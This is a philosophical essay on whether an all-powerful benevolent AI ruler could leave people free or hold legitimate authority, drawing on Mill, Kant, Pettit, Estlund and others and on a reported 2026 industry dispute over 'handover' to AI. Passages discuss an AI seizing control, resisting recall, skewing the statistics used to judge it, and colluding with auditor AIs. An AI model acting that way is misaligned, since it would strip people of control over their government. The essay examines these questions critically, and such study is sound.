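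The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), discussed a common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of getting a good despot. For the sake of argument, he assumed a despot who made good laws and appointed good officials. He thought this was a huge concession, because such a ruler would have to know how every branch of government was working in every district, and a king has only 24 hours in his day. A machine that could run thousands of copies of itself would fit Mill's assumption much better than any king.

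Mill objected that the ruler's subjects would be "a mentally passive people". Few of us study a difficult problem unless we expect our thinking to have some practical effect, so people who decided nothing would stop informing themselves about public questions. They might still run their households well, and a few might do excellent science. But Mill expected their moral capacities to shrink too, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it.

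Mill thought that in a fairly advanced country, a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because comfortable subjects lose the will to resist. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too passive to rebel against Tiberius. As long as an incorruptible machine kept running, no tyrant would succeed it. But if it broke down, people who had decided nothing for a century would have to govern themselves again.

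Mill offers historical illustrations of this decline but little evidence, and his argument also raises a problem for democracy. In an electorate of 10 million, one person's vote almost never changes the result, so most voters already have little practical reason to study politics. If democracy keeps people's minds active, it must do so largely through activities like jury service, local councils and campaigns. A benevolent machine could leave many of these to people.

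Mill considered a despot who allowed a free press and local self-government but kept final power. He thought this would prevent much of the harm of despotism, but that public opinion would sooner or later turn against one of the despot's policies. If the despot gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or live in permanent conflict with his people, which Mill expected him to lose. Educating people would only bring the conflict sooner, because a real education makes them want to control their own affairs.

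Mill's prediction that good despotism is unstable doesn't apply to a machine that nobody could overthrow, but his description of a despot's subjects does. However much liberty they had in practice, they would know that their ruler could take it back, and would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

Mill accepted a temporary dictator who used his power to remove obstacles to freedom. In *On Liberty*, he also accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided that it improved them and ended once they could learn from free discussion. This exception suited his employer of several decades, the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligent machine could claim the same exception for itself, since it might have better grounds for considering all of us immature than Mill had for considering Indians so.

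### Kant on making people happy

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), objected to benevolent rule regardless of its effects. A paternal government treats its subjects like children who can't tell what is good for them, and he called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He argued that people have different ideas of happiness, so nobody may impose his own on others. The state should protect each person's freedom to pursue happiness as he sees fit, as long as he leaves others the same freedom.

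For example, a machine might correctly calculate that a man would live nine years longer, and enjoy his life more, if he gave up mountaineering. If it banned him from climbing for that reason, Kant would say that it had wronged him. Kant would not object to the machine banning him from lighting fires on a dry hillside above a village, because that ban would protect the villagers.

This argument is strong against one way of using absolute power but weaker against the power itself. In the same essay, Kant describes the head of state as the only person whom nobody may coerce, and says that subjects who expect a law to make them unhappy can only obey. A law passes his test of justice if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. A machine that made only such laws, and otherwise left people alone, wouldn't be paternal.

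A benevolent machine might still be despotic in another of Kant's senses. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* notes that he also used the word for governments in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out. The political theorist Robert S. Taylor argues that Kant supported enlightened absolute monarchs only as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarchs themselves would begin. On that reading, a good machine ruler would have to be preparing to give up its power.

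Kant also thought people couldn't make such a ruler acceptable by agreeing to it. Someone who signed away all his rights would lose the right to make contracts, which would invalidate the one he had just signed. He wrote that no agreement can turn a person into something "like a domestic animal", even if it forbids the owner to maim or kill him. Kant denied full independence, including the vote, to women, servants and labourers. But if he was right about contracts, even a unanimous referendum couldn't make humanity the property of a machine.

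### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a theory on which the power itself is the problem. It comes from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who lived at the will of a master, or *dominus*. For Pettit, freedom is therefore the absence of domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he set three conditions for one party to dominate another:

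1. It can interfere with the other party.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. That power covers at least some of the choices open to the other party.

Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that interference includes removing one of a person's options, penalizing it, or deceiving the person about it. The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house.

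On Pettit's view, power is arbitrary if the people it affects don't control it, even if it isn't random or unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives his example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. When she begs for them that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

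Republicans often argue for this theory by imagining slaves whose kind master leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free. By that definition, a slave who learns to read his master's moods and flatters him into interfering less becomes freer. Republicans find this absurd, because the slave has only become better at coping with slavery. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated "slavery—not its mere incidents".

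Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as non-interference, compared a person's options to doors and held that someone is free if the doors are open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines a doorkeeper who can close any door whenever he likes. The person can walk through, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. An artificial ruler with absolute power would have the same control over every important option open to people in the country.

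Critics reply that, under this theory, domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses the gentle giant, who could overpower all his neighbours but never would. If the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, he dominates the whole village, and loving parents dominate their children. Republicans can answer that the giant doesn't really have this power if the police would arrest him for using it. That defence is reasonable in ordinary life, but it doesn't work for a machine ruler, because there would be no police to arrest it.

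### Sparrow on friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. A dog has the run of the house only because its owner lets it. A superintelligent machine could interfere in our choices, and we couldn't control whether it did, so it would dominate us. Sparrow concludes that making it friendly wouldn't make us free.

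Sparrow argues that a machine that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, and that power is compatible with our freedom only if we can resist it. Asking us what we want and listening carefully would not be enough, because citizens of a free country can also stop a government whose reasons they reject, if necessary by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to stop it.

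A harder objection to answer is that engineers could build the machine so that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that if the machine did want to harm us, it could, so we would still depend on its will. To leave us free, it would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something so limited would count as an agent. Fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests.

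There is very little difference between a machine that never wants to harm people and one that can't want to. Suppose the machine's software always ranks harming people last among its possible actions. Its robots are strong enough to attack us, but no situation could lead it to order an attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks that ordinary self-restraint doesn't reduce domination, but that an inner limit can if it disables the agent as a deep neurosis does. By that standard, a rigid enough design might remove the machine's power to attack people.

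But it would still let the machine decide what counts as harm. A machine that couldn't want to hurt a mountaineer could still ban him from climbing. Pettit counts this as domination, because he thinks power should follow people's interests as they themselves understand them. So the machine would also have to be unable to override people's decisions about their own lives and laws. Such a machine might well leave people free, but only because they would control it, and it would no longer be an absolute ruler.

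Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which says that free citizens can look each other in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone's power. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superintelligence, and would try to please it as dogs and cats try to please us. That seems likely if we were unsure of the machine's motives, but if we knew it was incorruptible, we would have no reason to flatter it.

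The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform institutions, for example by limiting an official's mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy cannot help when the domination comes from a gap in ability. The paper adds that Pettit's idea of contesting a decision assumes that the two sides have roughly comparable minds. A farmer can contest an engineer's plan for a dam by hiring another engineer, but it is unclear what would count as contesting the plan of a machine more capable than any living engineer.

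### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, suspects that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because we could make the same argument about God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want freedom, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want there to be no God.
4. So we should want there to be no God.

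The third premise rests on the claim that God could interfere in our choices without our control. Luck uses the philosophical idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and finds that everything Sparrow says about a friendly machine also applies to this God. God's goodness doesn't give us control over what God does. We couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument about machines but wants a perfectly good God to exist has to give up one of the premises.

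Luck thinks we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good agent stepping in when that is right. If new technology slowly corrupted humanity's desires until we decided to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten our luxuries, a machine that could never act against our interests would let us do it. A machine that could dominate us might stop us, and Luck thinks that machine is better. Luck's everyday example is parents, who dominate their children to some extent and could not care for them properly if they had none of that power.

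A convinced republican could accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. But I think the second premise is the weakest.

Freedom can be valuable without outweighing everything else, just as someone who values their health may reasonably donate a kidney. If that is right, domination by a friendly machine would be a real harm, but people would have to weigh it against the benefits. Sparrow comes close to accepting this when he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets.

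Luck's examples also make the machine look safer than it would be. The alien story stipulates that the machine is right, and God is good by definition. Parents' power ends when their children grow up, and courts can take a child away from cruel parents. Luck isn't confident that a real machine would deserve such power.

Luck also cites a remark in Pettit's *Republicanism*. After describing the restraints that a free state needs, Pettit worried that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain them. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's, but accepts that the remark may be only a figure of speech. It gives little support to an artificial ruler, because Pettit was asking who could reliably run a republic in which citizens control those in power. At most, it favours machine-like officials whom people could still overrule.

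### Whether a machine can be a master

In Pettit's view, only agents can dominate. Bad weather can ruin a farmer's plans, but it doesn't dominate him, because it has no will. If a governing machine were just a complicated mechanism, living under it might be more like living in a harsh climate than having a master.

Pettit's definition of an agent makes this hard to maintain. In his 2026 paper, he counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. The definition requires neither feelings nor consciousness, and he applies it to local councils and teams of lifeguards. A machine that tracked food supplies and adjusted its policies to prevent famine would easily qualify.

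Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power in order to dominate anyone. A machine that didn't realise it could overrule parliament wouldn't yet dominate the country, but few people would want their freedom to depend on a superintelligence staying unaware of its power. He also distinguishes having power over someone from possibly acquiring it. If there is a 5% chance that a machine will seize control next year, people have good reason to worry, but it doesn't dominate them this year. Once it has control, they have a complaint even if there is no chance it will ever mistreat them.

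When a machine has an owner, the owner may be the real master. Some warehouses use software that assigns work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind, and the workers usually have no way to contest its decisions. Most republicans would say that the employer dominates them through it. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Jonne Maas argues that even some innocent-looking AI systems dominate citizens, because basic liberties increasingly depend on them. The imagined ruler has no owner who can direct it, so the machine itself is the master if anyone is.

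In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people chiefly object to being inferior to another individual person, rather than to being dominated. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. The state can still make people inferior, because its officials are individual people.

If nobody controlled the machine and it treated everyone alike, no citizen would be under another person's political power. Someone whose main complaint against government is that it puts some people above others might prefer the machine to any human government. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can also be objectionable, but considers it less serious. His argument is about people, states and other groups, and he might say something different about a machine with a face, a voice and a personality, since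 people could more easily come to regard it as their superior.

Pettit illustrates the difference between inferiority and domination with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. If the problem is inferiority, Pettit argues, it would disappear if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having the power. If the problem is domination, Nora needs a change in the law. A benevolent machine is like the well-meaning Torvald, so its goodwill might be enough if the problem is inferiority, but not if it is domination.

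### If freedom means being left alone

Much of the argument that a good machine would make people unfree depends on the republican meaning of freedom, which the table compares with freedom as non-interference.

| What the ruler does | Freedom as non-interference | Freedom as non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Could interfere at will but never does | People are free | People are unfree |
| Bans climbing for the climbers' own good | Climbers lose some freedom | People are unfree, including those who never climb |
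| Deceives people into choosing what it prefers | The people it deceives lose some freedom | People are unfree, including those it never deceives |
| Enforces laws that citizens control | People lose some freedom | The laws don't make people unfree |

On the non-interference view, people could be freer under the machine than in a democracy. If a democratic government forbade 100 things someone might want to do, and the machine forbade only 60 of them, the change would make that person freer. Republican theorists would compare the machine to an empire that governs a colony lightly. The colonists might face more laws after independence, but few people would say that independence had made their country less free.

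On both Berlin's and Pettit's views, people would be unfree under a machine that removed most of their options and trained them to be content without them. Berlin observed that if freedom only meant being able to do what you prefer, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He therefore counted all the options open to a person, including those the person doesn't want.

Kant's objection to forcing people to be happy also holds on either view, because force is interference. Mill's objection holds too, because it concerns people's abilities and characters, and people could lose the capacity to govern themselves without anyone interfering with them.

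Some critics say that non-domination is just a roundabout way of describing security against interference. With a human master the two are hard to separate, because kind masters can change their minds, go bankrupt or die. For the same reason, slavery is a poor test of whether they differ. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that they are wrong for many reasons. Our horror at the kind master may partly be a reaction to the violence he could still use.

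An incorruptible machine is a better test of the disagreement between Pettit and his critics because, by assumption, it will never turn bad. On the critics' view, people it left alone would be as free as anyone could be, but on Pettit's they would still be unfree, because they would be living by its permission. Many people would probably feel that something was missing, but that intuition may come from experience with rulers who could turn bad, since no one has ever lived under one who was certain to stay good.

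Even a convinced republican needn't think non-domination matters more than anything else. A country could regulate every detail of life through rules its citizens controlled, and most people would hate living there. Someone might reasonably accept a master to end famine or prevent a nuclear war.

The fair comparison for a machine ruler is an equally capable machine that only gives advice. Suppose the ruler would adopt 100 good policies, and people would accept 90 of them from the adviser. Giving the machine absolute power would then add only the other 10, which people would have rejected after hearing its reasons.

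## Legitimacy, accountability and the power to take control back

People can ignore a machine that only gives advice, so it needs no right to rule. If it gives orders, it needs that right, and being correct about policy may not be enough to establish it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund divides the right to rule into authority and legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands can create moral duties, so that a tax law makes it wrong not to pay. It has legitimacy, in his narrower sense, if the way it produced its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them, for instance by jailing people who don't pay. A machine could use robots to force everyone to pay a tax without having either authority or legitimacy.

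Estlund argues that expertise doesn't create authority. He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so experts who want to govern need some other basis for giving orders.

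In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund illustrated this with religion. If whoever knows the truth may rule, then whether Catholics may rule everyone else depends only on whether Catholicism is true. Estlund thought that couldn't be right, and that replacing Catholics with economists didn't improve the argument. He held that a claim to expertise can justify political power only if all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones, could accept it. Objections from crazy or vicious people, such as Nazis, don't count. He doubted that any claim that some citizens know better than the rest would meet this condition. Highly educated voters, for example, might share an unnoticed bias, and it would be reasonable to worry about this even if no such bias existed.

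A machine would avoid part of this problem. Its supporters would claim that it knows better than everybody, so they wouldn't be placing one group of citizens above another. People also accept a machine's superiority when they can check it, as they can with a calculator. But they could reasonably worry that a machine ruler had picked up hidden biases from its makers, and there is no agreed way to check who knows best about abortion or the treatment of animals. A machine might one day meet Estlund's condition, but being right wouldn't be enough, because people would also have to agree widely about its moral judgement.

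Estlund also thinks fairness isn't enough. A coin flip treats everyone equally, because no one has any influence over the result, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must respect even a mistaken verdict, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth.

Suppose juries reach the wrong verdict in 100 of 1,000 trials and a machine would in only 10. On Estlund's view, the machine's owners would still have no right to imprison the people it found guilty. Someone who judges institutions by their results would reply that keeping juries means 90 more wrong verdicts.

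The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the 2006 debate, took roughly that side. In *The Bossy Majority*, he wrote that majorities boss people around too, for example by imposing tariffs, and that doing so without knowing better seems even more arrogant. Estlund accepted in *On Bosses* that majorities give orders just as a panel of economists would. He said that bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" isn't enough to make them so. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that this reason sounded much better than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's condition came close to assuming what it was meant to prove. The charge of circularity has some force, because Estlund has to say which views are reasonable and he leaves most of the details open.

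The philosopher Richard Arneson defends the results-based view in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*. He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, but only because democracy produces better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. The same reasoning would favour rule by a machine if it produced better consequences. Even on this view, ten good years wouldn't justify its rule if the eleventh was likely to be a disaster, and somebody would have to judge how likely that was.

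### Rule that nobody can follow

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, thinks that both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, it might be fine to mistreat witnesses whenever this made verdicts more accurate. If only procedures mattered, a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions would be fine too. His argument against rule by algorithm has three steps:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
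2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher worries that officials will gradually defer to software because it works, not that a machine will seize power. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. This reduces waste, but workers can't find anything without the software, and they couldn't follow how it works even though they know what it is for.

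That may be enough in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks citizens are entitled to more. If an algorithm selects someone for a tax audit, that person should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the choice, at least in outline. He thinks systems that allow this are hard to build because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning systems often produce results without an explanation, and each program depends on many others. Yet he doesn't want to abolish algorithmic systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and they might be less biased than officials. He considers the loss of legitimacy a serious drawback to weigh against these benefits.

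In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (London School of Economics, 2025), Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public, though it isn't wrong in itself. For example, a minister who closes a hospital and refuses to say why has failed in her duty to answer to the public. But algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore needs new grounds.

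This is a useful correction to Danaher, but it does little to justify a machine ruler. If a machine can't owe people an explanation, that seems like a reason not to give it power over them, just as we wouldn't appoint a judge who was exempt from the law. The duties might also belong to the people who put the machine in charge. They could answer for its decisions while they were able to change them, but not after a permanent handoff.

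Better explanations would solve only part of the problem. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk examines a popular kind, which tells people what they would have to change to get a different decision. A child protection system might tell parents that they can have their child back if they move house or stop drinking. This advice is useful, but the parents can't question it, and ignoring it may mean not getting their child back. Publishing technical details mainly empowers the experts who can read them. Pamuk would rather have governments justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have chosen politically. A machine ruler could write such a justification, but citizens would also need somebody to hold responsible if it was bad.

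### A magical box and five objections

Sætra would let people set a society's goals and AI choose the policies. To test this idea, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that does much better than human experts in rigorous tests, though nobody can work out how. He considers five objections to letting such a box, or an AI like it, make policy.

The first objection comes from Aristotle's idea that people are political animals, who can't be fully satisfied without taking part in politics. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most people in modern democracies take little part in politics anyway.

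He also considers the objection that people won't regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. He replies that they would still choose the society's values, and might help design the algorithms. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, which made the service more efficient and the results seem fairer. This is a good answer to the worry that people would reject the machine, but whether people accept a ruler is a separate question from whether it has a right to rule. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises other writers on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with things like acceptance, accuracy and expertise.

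Some people think machines shouldn't make decisions that affect human wellbeing because machines can't be moral. Sætra points out that this would rule out even the systems that help drivers brake. He adds that a machine that can't be moral can't be immoral either, which would be an advantage if power corrupts. But a machine with a badly chosen goal could do just as much damage without being immoral.

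Sætra worries less than Danaher about lack of transparency, because politicians already rely on economists whose calculations they don't understand, and can judge a new tax system by its effects. The remaining objection is that nobody would be accountable for the machine's mistakes. Sætra suggests making its producers legally responsible or creating a human council to supervise it.

These replies work fairly well for the system Sætra has in mind. People would set its goals, and they could intervene or reduce its role if it failed. He thinks they would need to, since the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many machine learning systems trained on normal behaviour. He also warns that putting AI in power partly means putting the companies that create it in power. But a machine under these controls is more like a civil service than an absolute ruler. Without the council and the public's power to change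 the machine's goals, his answers about participation and accountability would fail.

### When overseers can't judge the ruler

Sætra's council would be useful only if its members could tell whether the machine was governing well. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost argues that theories of government in general, not just Pettit's, assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which had always been true and so didn't need to be stated.

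Central banks show how non-experts usually hold experts accountable. The banks publish minutes, their officials answer questions from legislators, and governments can replace their leaders. If the minutes are vague, a legislator with a good economist on her staff can still ask awkward questions. Rost argues that a vastly more capable ruler would weaken all of these checks at once, because each one depends on people being able to judge the ruler's performance for themselves.

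Several checks on a ruler catch more abuses if they don't all have the same blind spots. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of serious abuses. If they fail independently, 8 abuses in 1,000 will escape all three, compared with 200 if they all miss the same ones.

Rost separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, provided the judges received warnings about its limitations. People couldn't examine the program's reasoning because its developer claimed it as a trade secret. Disclosure could solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if a machine ruler relied on steps that no human mind could follow. Rost expects a machine ruler to rely on such steps, since its advantage over human rulers would come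 from thinking in ways they can't.

People could still try to judge the machine by its results, as Arneson and Sætra would, but Rost thinks this would be difficult too. Nobody would know what would have happened without the machine, and it could influence the statistics people used to assess it. Perhaps only the machine could tell whether those statistics measured what people cared about.

Rost may be too pessimistic about some decisions. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, and citizens can count deaths from famine without understanding agricultural policy. They could also use other AI systems as auditors, if those systems weren't cooperating with the ruler. Decisions are harder to check when their effects are slow or difficult to measure, as in children's education. Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would limit such machines to areas where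 people can assess the outcomes, and would have several machines check each other.

He also considers the objection that his standards come from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler is bound to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. So that test doesn't exclude every unelected body, though his reply won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter.

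### The dispute of November 2026

In his June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog tries to answer the charge that handing power to AI would disenfranchise people. He notes that people already hand power to elected representatives and that few object to denying children the vote. He finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only for its results, and says nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. He also suggests a deal in which humans would keep the solar system and AI would decide how to use the rest of the universe. He adds that if almost all future minds are digital, keeping power in human hands might disenfranchise far more beings than handing it to AI would.

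Representatives are a weak comparison, since voters can dismiss them. The deal is more attractive, but humans would need some way to enforce it once AI controlled nearly everything else. His point about digital minds is the most serious, because excluding conscious beings from politics could be a great injustice. But it supports giving AIs votes, not giving one of them power that nobody can remove. Even votes would require new rules, because if every copy of a model could vote, a company could outvote 200 million people by running 201 million copies.

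On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to the idea, supposedly widespread at Anthropic, of letting superintelligent AI make some of humanity's decisions. In a statement reproduced by NDTV Profit, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

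Amodei is right about the argument he gives, which relies on legitimacy. Another old argument against autocracy is that power corrupts the autocrat. That argument might not apply to a machine in the same form, but Amodei's doesn't depend on whether it does.

Amodei was more open to AI taking over particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, though he thought some uses, such as building more powerful AI, might need limits. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Earlier that month, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, but said not everyone who expects it thinks it would be good.

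Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had also rejected the idea, shortly after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote, according to Common Dreams. He wanted a future in which everyone has more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to change course. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had neither named an alternative nor said that Meta would slow down. Fithian's own proposal was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an agreement with China.

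The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes a handover but makes a similar complaint about most of its other opponents. He sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan", because he thinks they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from wiser AIs, will work something out. He discusses a more detailed proposal by the AI researcher Boaz Barak, who would use aligned AI to help people monitor and control other AI, keeping misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. This would require limiting the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

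This criticism is fair, but it concerns whether people can avoid being ruled by AI. It doesn't give AI the right to rule, just as an army doesn't gain the right to occupy a country merely because nobody can stop it.

### Consent and elections

A machine might gain the right to rule if people agreed to it. Few governments could pass a strict test of consent. Locke thought people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits, but Estlund objects that they could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking them. A machine would need explicit agreement. If 70% of people voted for it in a referendum, the other 30% wouldn't have consented, and neither would anyone born later. Consent under threat doesn't count either. If people believed the only alternative was rule by a hostile country's machine, they could complain that they had no real choice.

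Elections require less, because we usually expect the losing side to accept the result. A Forethought podcast with Bentham's Bulldog discusses elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude". If such a machine won a fair election, served a fixed term and obeyed the courts, Estlund's question would have roughly the same answer as it does for a human president. The machine would be boss because it had won under a procedure that reasonable people could accept. But the procedure is acceptable largely because voters can choose someone else next time, so a machine that won once and then ruled forever would lose that justification.

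### Whether people could take power back

In emergencies, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because dictators weren't vastly more capable than everyone else, lived among people who expected them to step down, and would suffer if they refused. He doubts pressures like these would restrain a superintelligent machine.

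Rost sees only a few ways such a machine could remain removable. It might want to obey a recall, or its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to guarantee either. It might be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the superior ruler people had wanted. He also leaves open the possibility that it might conclude for itself that it should accept recall, because people's trust would help it govern.

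A right to recall a ruler far more capable than the people it governs would depend largely on the ruler's cooperation. It could still be useful, because a machine that was causing harm by mistake might obey an order to stop, as a loyal general who is losing a war might accept dismissal. But recall would probably fail when people needed it most, against a machine that had turned against them.

People would have a better chance of taking back control if they still did some of the work of government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its officials, and that the founders of the United States assumed both would exist. If machines that obeyed the ruler replaced the clerks, police and soldiers, there might be nobody left to carry out a recall.

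The rules for recall also matter. Rost's imagined arrangement includes regular reauthorisation, so the machine would lose its power unless people renewed it. Suppose that 55% of voters want to remove the machine, 45% want to keep it, and any decision requires 60%. Neither side has enough votes, so the machine stays if the law requires a vote to remove it, but loses its power if the law requires a vote to renew it.

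Bentham's Bulldog favours a legal way for humans to take power back, something like a constitutional convention, if they hand it over early. But he doesn't accept that keeping humans in charge is clearly the safer choice, because humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is true, but a handover may be impossible to reverse, while people who wait a year can usually still choose it.

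Another question in the podcast is whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One reason to make a handoff to a machine permanent is that people might take power back when they shouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government by a good machine is worth 100, government by a bad machine is worth 0 and human government is worth 50. If there is an 80% chance that the machine is good, a permanent handoff is worth 80 on average. If people would always recall a bad machine and never a good one, a reversible handoff is worth 90. But if they would also recall a good machine 30% of the time, it is worth only 78.

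With these numbers, the power of recall improves the average result only if people would recall a good machine less than 25% of the time. If recall worked against only half of bad machines, the limit would fall to 12.5%. The calculation leaves out any value in self-government itself. For someone like Amodei, that value would be a reason to keep the power of recall even if people sometimes used it badly. Odysseus's example also supports a temporary restraint better than a permanent one, since his sailors untied him once they had passed the Sirens.

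Recall would also be of little use if people had lost the ability to govern themselves, as Mill feared they would under a good despot. Officials who had spent their careers reviewing a machine's proposals might not notice that they could no longer produce good ones themselves. To keep their skills, they would need to make some real decisions without help, perhaps by running one department or region for a year at a time. They would probably govern worse than the machine, and the better the machine governed, the harder it would be to persuade voters to accept this.
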